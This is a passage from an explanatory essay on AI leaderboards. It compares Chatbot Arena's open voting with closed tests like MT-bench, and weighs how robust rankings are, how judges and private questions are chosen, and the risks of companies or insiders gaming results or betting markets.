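Huang, Shen and colleagues make a rough comparison between Chatbot Arena and MT-bench, in which experts judged models' answers to 80 questions written to separate strong models from weak ones. Changing the top-ranked model on MT-bench required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, compared with 0.003% on Chatbot Arena. The judges and the questions may explain part of the difference. But MT-bench compared only six models, and a short list can have gaps so wide that the same model would lead under almost any kind of voting.

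Closed tests have significant drawbacks. Arena's questions come from people who want an answer, and they change as people find new uses for AI, whereas a fixed set of questions gradually becomes easier and less like what people ask. Automatic scoring suits questions with one right answer, but someone still has to choose the judges for essays or advice. Huang, Nasr and colleagues cite research in which paid online workers rated the same kind of text very differently from schoolteachers. An AI judge is cheaper, but researchers have shown that companies could game it too.

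*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that rankings based on open votes measure how persuasive an answer is to a typical user more than how well a model handles long tasks with real consequences. A well-made closed test is probably more useful for choosing a model to run a company's accounts, though Arena might be the better guide for choosing a chatbot for the public.

With private questions, outsiders also have to trust whoever holds them. Nobody else can check whether the questions are fair or the marking is correct, and a company whose model runs on its own computers receives the questions whenever somebody tests the model. Companies can still try many versions and publish the best score, unless the testers limit attempts.

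Settling bets with a closed test instead of a public vote replaces thousands of anonymous voters with a few people who know the score before anyone else. They could trade on that knowledge, or leak the questions to a company whose model they had bet on. But a small group is easier to identify and bar from trading.
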